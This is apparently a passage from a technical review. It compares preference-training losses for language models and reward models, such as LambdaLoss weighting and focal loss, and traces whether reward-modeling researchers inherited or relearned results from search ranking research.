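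Zhou and colleagues justify using NDCG by pointing out that it rose together with the win rate during training. This is weak support, because almost any measure that improves with training would show the same pattern within a run. Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an ablation in which they held either the grade factor or the position factor constant. The full weight did best on both summaries and dialogue.

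### Ranking answers in two languages

In August 2026, Lee and colleagues applied LambdaLoss to language models that are weaker in other languages than in English. For a prompt in Korean, for example, they ranked four answers in this order: the preferred answer in Korean, its English version, the rejected answer in Korean, and its English version. This order favors both better answers and answers in the prompt's language. They used 3,000 translated examples per language, holding out a tenth for testing and training on the rest. They mostly used the weight that depends on the distance between positions.

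The table gives win rates, corrected for answer length, for Llama 3 8B against the same model before preference training. DPO used the same answers but compared only those in the language of the prompt.

| Language | DPO | Ranked list of four |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 60.2% | 62.5% |
| Indonesian | 59.2% | 68.0% |
| Korean | 65.0% | 68.5% |
| Swahili | 46.2% | 61.8% |
| Bengali | 34.8% | 53.9% |

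The ranked list adds comparisons between languages, which could explain much of this improvement. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained with equal weights on all six pairs. Results dropped noticeably, to below those of all three LambdaLoss weightings, partly because the model more often answered in English.

Lee and colleagues chose grades that put less emphasis on the top answer. The usual formula gives the four answers values of 7, 3, 1 and 0, but they set the values by hand to 9, 7, 5 and 4, which halves the difference between the top two. The flatter values gave better raw win rates in four of the five languages (for example, 68.8% against 66.5% in Korean) but a worse one in Swahili (62.2% against 66.5%). LambdaRank's weights and the distance-based weights both performed well, although only LambdaRank's depend on how high in the list a pair stands. The policy-training results support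 unequal weights more clearly than they support the particular discount that search engines need.

### Weighting by difficulty in reward models

None of these trials trained a reward model with lambda weights. The Skywork-Reward comparison trained reward models with eight losses, but none of those losses used an answer's position in a list. The closest were two focal losses, which weight each pair by how difficult it is for the scorer.

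Researchers often use focal loss in image classification when some classes are much rarer than others, because it emphasizes examples that are hard to classify. For a pair of answers, it is

σ(−d)^γ · log(1 + e^(−d))

where γ sets how strongly the loss discounts easy pairs. At γ = 0 it is the ordinary logistic loss. With γ = 2, the pushes compare as follows:

| Score gap | Logistic | Focal, γ = 2 |
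|---|---|---|
| −3 (wrong order) | 0.953 | 1.127 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.298 |
| 3 (right order) | 0.047 | 0.0003 |

Focal loss thus adds to the extra weight that the logistic gradient already gives misordered pairs. It works on isolated pairs because it needs neither a list nor grades, but it doesn't account for how serious a mistake is. In the four-document example, it would weight D and A, the pair whose scores are furthest apart in the wrong order, even more heavily than RankNet does, whereas LambdaRank gives more weight to B and A.

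The second focal loss keeps the weight at 1 for every misordered pair and lowers it only for correctly ordered pairs, as the gap between their scores grows. It is meant to discourage near-ties, so it is a poor choice when two answers are equally good.

Compared with the standard logistic loss, plain focal loss raised accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat comparisons from 91.4% to 91.8% and on reasoning from 96.1% to 96.5%, but lowered it on ordinary chat from 95.8% to 94.3%. Rescaling the score gap alone lowered accuracy on ordinary chat by at least as much, so these differences do not show that focusing on difficult pairs helps or harms a reward model.

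Noisy labels can distort both kinds of weight. A good scorer gives a low probability to the labeled order of a mislabeled pair, so focal loss gives that pair extra influence. LambdaRank is most sensitive to a wrong top grade. If an assessor had given document B its 4 by mistake, the largest push in the example would be wrong.

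## Who cited whom, and what counts as relearning

RankNet and InstructGPT's reward model share a loss, and several refinements of that loss also appear in both fields. The match alone doesn't show where the later researchers got them. Their route could have been:

- *Inheritance*: they took the result from search research, directly or through other work that had taken it from there.
- *Independent derivation from a common source*: both groups started from something older, such as the Bradley–Terry model, and neither needed the other.
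- *Relearning*: reward-model researchers found or proposed the result again, without using an earlier search result that already contained it.

Independent derivation and relearning can occur together. Researchers may take a formula from statistics, credit it fully, and then present a use of it as new when search researchers had already tried that use. If they only apply the formula and cite its source, this does not count as relearning, because they haven't found or proposed anything again.

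### Four premises

The argument that reward-model researchers relearned search results has four premises, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Premise | Evidence that would establish it | Evidence that would not |
|---|---|---|
| The loss, or other result, is the same | A derivation of one from the other | A shared name, such as "margin" |
| Search researchers had published it | A dated work that contains the result itself | A work that contains only part of it |
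| The later researchers did not use it | Their own account of how they found it, or a claim to be first | A missing citation |
| It would have carried over | A test or argument under the conditions of reward modeling | Success at ranking pages |

If the first three premises hold, reward-model researchers repeated earlier work. Concluding that reading the search literature would have saved them the effort also requires the fourth premise.

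Published papers can settle the first two premises. For the loss, a few lines of algebra are enough. The second premise can easily fail, because an earlier paper often contains only part of a later result. For example, the LambdaRank paper explained how to score each item once, but it did not show that shuffled comparisons make a large reward model overfit.

The third premise is about what people had read, and papers are only indirect evidence of that. Researchers may not cite a work because they have never heard of it, learned the idea from a colleague, or think it too familiar to need a reference. Their reports of their own experiments are more informative. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they had found that people gave these more consistently than numerical scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*,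 trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories and summarize texts. In early experiments, they too found that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained numbers. Search researchers had reported in 2008 that assessors find preferences easier to state than grades, but both later teams ran their own tests, so they probably did not rely on that result.

The same example shows why the fourth premise is hard to establish. Judging two web pages is unlike judging two clips of a simulated robot, so a careful team would have run its own test even after reading the search paper. The results also varied by task. When Christiano and colleagues trained reward models on simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better than fitting each clip's true total reward, but neither method was consistently better on Atari games.

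### RankNet's own sources

Burges and colleagues followed Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer in training RankNet on pairs. For the logistic function that converts a score difference into a probability, they cite a 1988 paper by Baum and Wilczek on training neural networks to predict probabilities. They did not derive the loss from the Bradley–Terry model. They mention Bradley and Terry only after the derivation, alongside a 1998 paper on building classifiers from pairwise comparisons, to reject the two works' assumption of underlying strengths.

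Three years later, in a paper on ranking with ties, Zhou, Xue and colleagues credited RankNet with the first use of the Bradley–Terry model in learning ranking functions. That is a fair description of the formula, but RankNet's developers did not present it that way.

RankNet's reference list also omits Springall, whose 1973 regression is equivalent to a linear RankNet with hard labels, and Rao and Kupper, who modeled ties in 1967. If a missing reference were enough to prove relearning, search researchers would have relearned statistics too.

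### Four accounts of the reward-model loss

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, co-wrote four papers that made reward models prominent between 2017 and 2022, and each paper credits a different source.

In the 2017 paper on robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues name Bradley and Terry as the source of their loss. They also describe it as a special case of a choice rule from psychology by Luce and Shepard, and they compare rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. (In the common version of Elo, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 points.)

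Christiano and colleagues credit two papers by Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, for the basic approach of learning a reward from preferences and then optimizing it. Their way of asking people for preferences closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. All three papers are about teaching agents how to behave. The earlier researchers had assumed that rewards were simple functions of hand-coded features, whereas Christiano and colleagues used neural networks. They say their key contribution was scaling the approach up to much more complex tasks. They cite no work on ranking search results.

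This is good evidence of independent derivation because it goes beyond the lack of citations to search research. The statistical and psychological works cited in the 2017 paper supply the whole formula, and neural networks were by then a standard replacement for linear functions. Search research could still have influenced the paper indirectly, through the sources that Akrour or Wilson used, but the 2017 reference list would not show this.

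Two groups that start from the same formula will reach many of the same conclusions. Burges and colleagues noted that adding a constant to all scores leaves the ranking unchanged. Christiano and colleagues noted that the data do not determine the overall level of the rewards, so they shifted the rewards to an average of zero. Each observation follows from one line of algebra, so their agreement is not evidence of borrowing.

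In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues cited Christiano's paper for the idea of asking people to pick the best response. They showed labelers four options at a time. Their reward model predicts the choice with the first step of the Plackett–Luce model, which for two options is the Bradley–Terry probability. They cited neither Bradley and Terry nor any work on learning to rank.

A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used comparisons between two options to train models that summarize Reddit posts. Their loss is therefore exactly RankNet's loss with hard labels. They write in the related work section that their "reward modeling approach was developed in prior work on learning to rank", and they cite Tie-Yan Liu's 2011 book on learning to rank and four papers on ranking search results. Two of these papers, from 1989 and 1994, use explicit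 judgments. The other two, the 2002 RankSVM paper and the 2005 eye-tracking study, are by Joachims and colleagues and concern clicks.

This paper therefore can't be accused of failing to cite earlier work, but it credits the field as a whole rather than RankNet. Its reference list has no entry for Burges or for Bradley and Terry, and RankSVM uses the hinge loss, so a reader looking for the origin of the logistic version would have to start from Liu's book.

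The credit also doesn't prove that Stiennon and colleagues got their loss from search. Six of the nine had worked on the 2019 paper, and they could have derived the new loss without the ranking literature, by reducing that paper's four options to two. They may have meant only to acknowledge that search researchers came first, not to describe how they arrived at the method. And the credit covers only the reward model. For their decision to collect comparisons instead of ratings, they cite another 2019 paper, on evaluating dialogue systems, not the search assessors' results from 2008.

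In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues cite Stiennon and colleagues for the loss and describe RLHF as a technique originally developed for simple simulated robots and Atari games. They do not cite Bradley and Terry, Burges, Joachims or Liu's book.

| Paper | Source credited for the loss or approach | Cites Bradley and Terry | Cites RankNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Statistics, psychology and earlier reinforcement learning | Yes | No |
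| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Christiano and colleagues | No | No |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Learning to rank | No | No |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Stiennon and colleagues | No | No |

None of the four teams claims to have invented the loss. Ziegler and colleagues say their results came from straightforwardly applying reward learning to language, and Ouyang and colleagues call their work a direct application of RLHF. On this evidence, the broad claim that reward-model researchers relearned RankNet's loss is wrong. They could have taken the loss from statistics alone, and by 2020 some of them were crediting search research in print.

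### What a missing citation can show

InstructGPT supports the reply that a missing citation does not prove ignorance. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Ryan Lowe and Paul Christiano co-wrote both that paper and OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries, which included a sentence crediting learning to rank. So the team knew of the field two years before InstructGPT, even though they didn't cite it there. InstructGPT cites the 2020 paper for the loss instead of tracing it further back, which is normal practice.

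A reader who starts with InstructGPT, though, gets a history of RLHF that begins with robots in 2017, and can find the link to search only by following a citation to an earlier paper and reading its related-work section. Later developers did start from InstructGPT. CHEEMS, which presents a Chinese reward model, cites it when explaining how answers are batched. A missing citation may therefore be weak evidence of what the writers knew and still affect what their readers learn.

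By 2024, the usual account had changed again. In their paper on ties, Liu and colleagues cite Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. as examples of approaches that assume the Bradley–Terry model. This is mathematically correct for two options, but neither of those two papers cites Bradley and Terry, and one names learning to rank instead. Anyone who reconstructs the history from recent papers will therefore trace the approach to statistics, although the researchers themselves had pointed to search.

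Both groups could draw on statistics, which convincingly explains their shared logistic formula and how they could arrive at the same model of ties. It doesn't explain shared results that depend on a ranked page, such as LambdaRank's weights or the corrections for users' habit of clicking the first result. Bradley and Terry's paper contains neither, so a reward-model researcher who proposed one of them again would have either found it in another source or relearned it.

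### The claim to be first with ties

The clearest case of relearning comes from the 2024 paper on ties. Liu and colleagues list as a contribution that, to the best of their knowledge, "we are the first to propose the use of BTT to model human preference". BTT is their abbreviation for Rao and Kupper's version of the Bradley–Terry model with ties. Sixteen years earlier, Zhou, Xue and colleagues had used the same formulas to train a ranking function on preferences about document relevance.

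Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because Rao and Kupper, whom Liu and colleagues cite, had already devised the model for judges who compare two items. Liu and colleagues probably meant preferences between the answers of language models, since their introduction, examples and experiments on real text all concern language models.

On that reading, the 2008 paper doesn't contradict them. A paper by Chen, Yang and colleagues might, since it had tested both Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's in DPO shortly before. The two papers appeared so close together that neither team can be blamed for missing the other's work.

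The charge of relearning still applies if the claim is limited to language models, because it concerns the content of the proposal, not its wording. The loss for a tie is the same function of the score gap whether the items are web pages or answers, and the date of the earlier paper shows that it proposed this loss first.

The evidence for the third premise goes beyond a missing citation. The references include Rao and Kupper's paper, a statistics textbook and the standard works on RLHF, but neither RankNet nor the 2008 paper. (The Zhou they cite is the lead author of an unrelated 2023 paper on training with several objectives.) The claim to be first is stronger evidence. Researchers who knew about the 2008 paper would have had every reason to mention it there, if only to explain how their setting differed. They could have known about it and thought it irrelevant, but it is more likely that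 they had not come across it.

The fourth premise holds only in part. The loss would have carried over unchanged, and a reader of the 2008 paper would have known that training on ties can improve a model that scores items by their content. But the search researchers measured success by NDCG, whereas Liu and colleagues were mainly concerned with the size of the gaps between rewards, which matters for training a policy but not for sorting a page. The search paper would have given them the method and some evidence for it, but not their main reason for using it.

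The overlap therefore affects only one of their three stated contributions. If they withdrew the claim to be first, the other two would still stand: their formula for the bias and correction for data without ties, and their experiment with ties labeled by language models.

Liu and colleagues also had a precedent in RLHF research. They write that conventional preference data sets do not allow ties, but Christiano and colleagues, whom they cite in their first sentence on RLHF, had collected ties from people and trained on them with a target of 0.5. That treatment is simpler than Rao and Kupper's, so it does not refute the priority claim. But it shows that a citation does not prove the later researchers drew on everything relevant in the work they cite.

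### Open borrowing in LiPO

LiPO, also from 2024, makes the connection to search explicit by crediting the ranking literature for the losses it uses, including LambdaRank's weights. This is inheritance in the full sense, because LiPO names the earlier work and builds its method from it.

LiPO and the paper on ties came out in the same year and dealt with the same kind of preference data. LiPO built on search research, but the team that wrote about ties apparently missed a directly relevant part of it. Anyone who argues that the field relearned something therefore has to show this for a particular result and a particular paper.

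LiPO also partly answers those who think results from search are too remote to be worth citing. Its team tested whether weights designed for web pages would suit a language model by comparing the weighted loss with an unweighted one, which is the kind of test the fourth premise requires.
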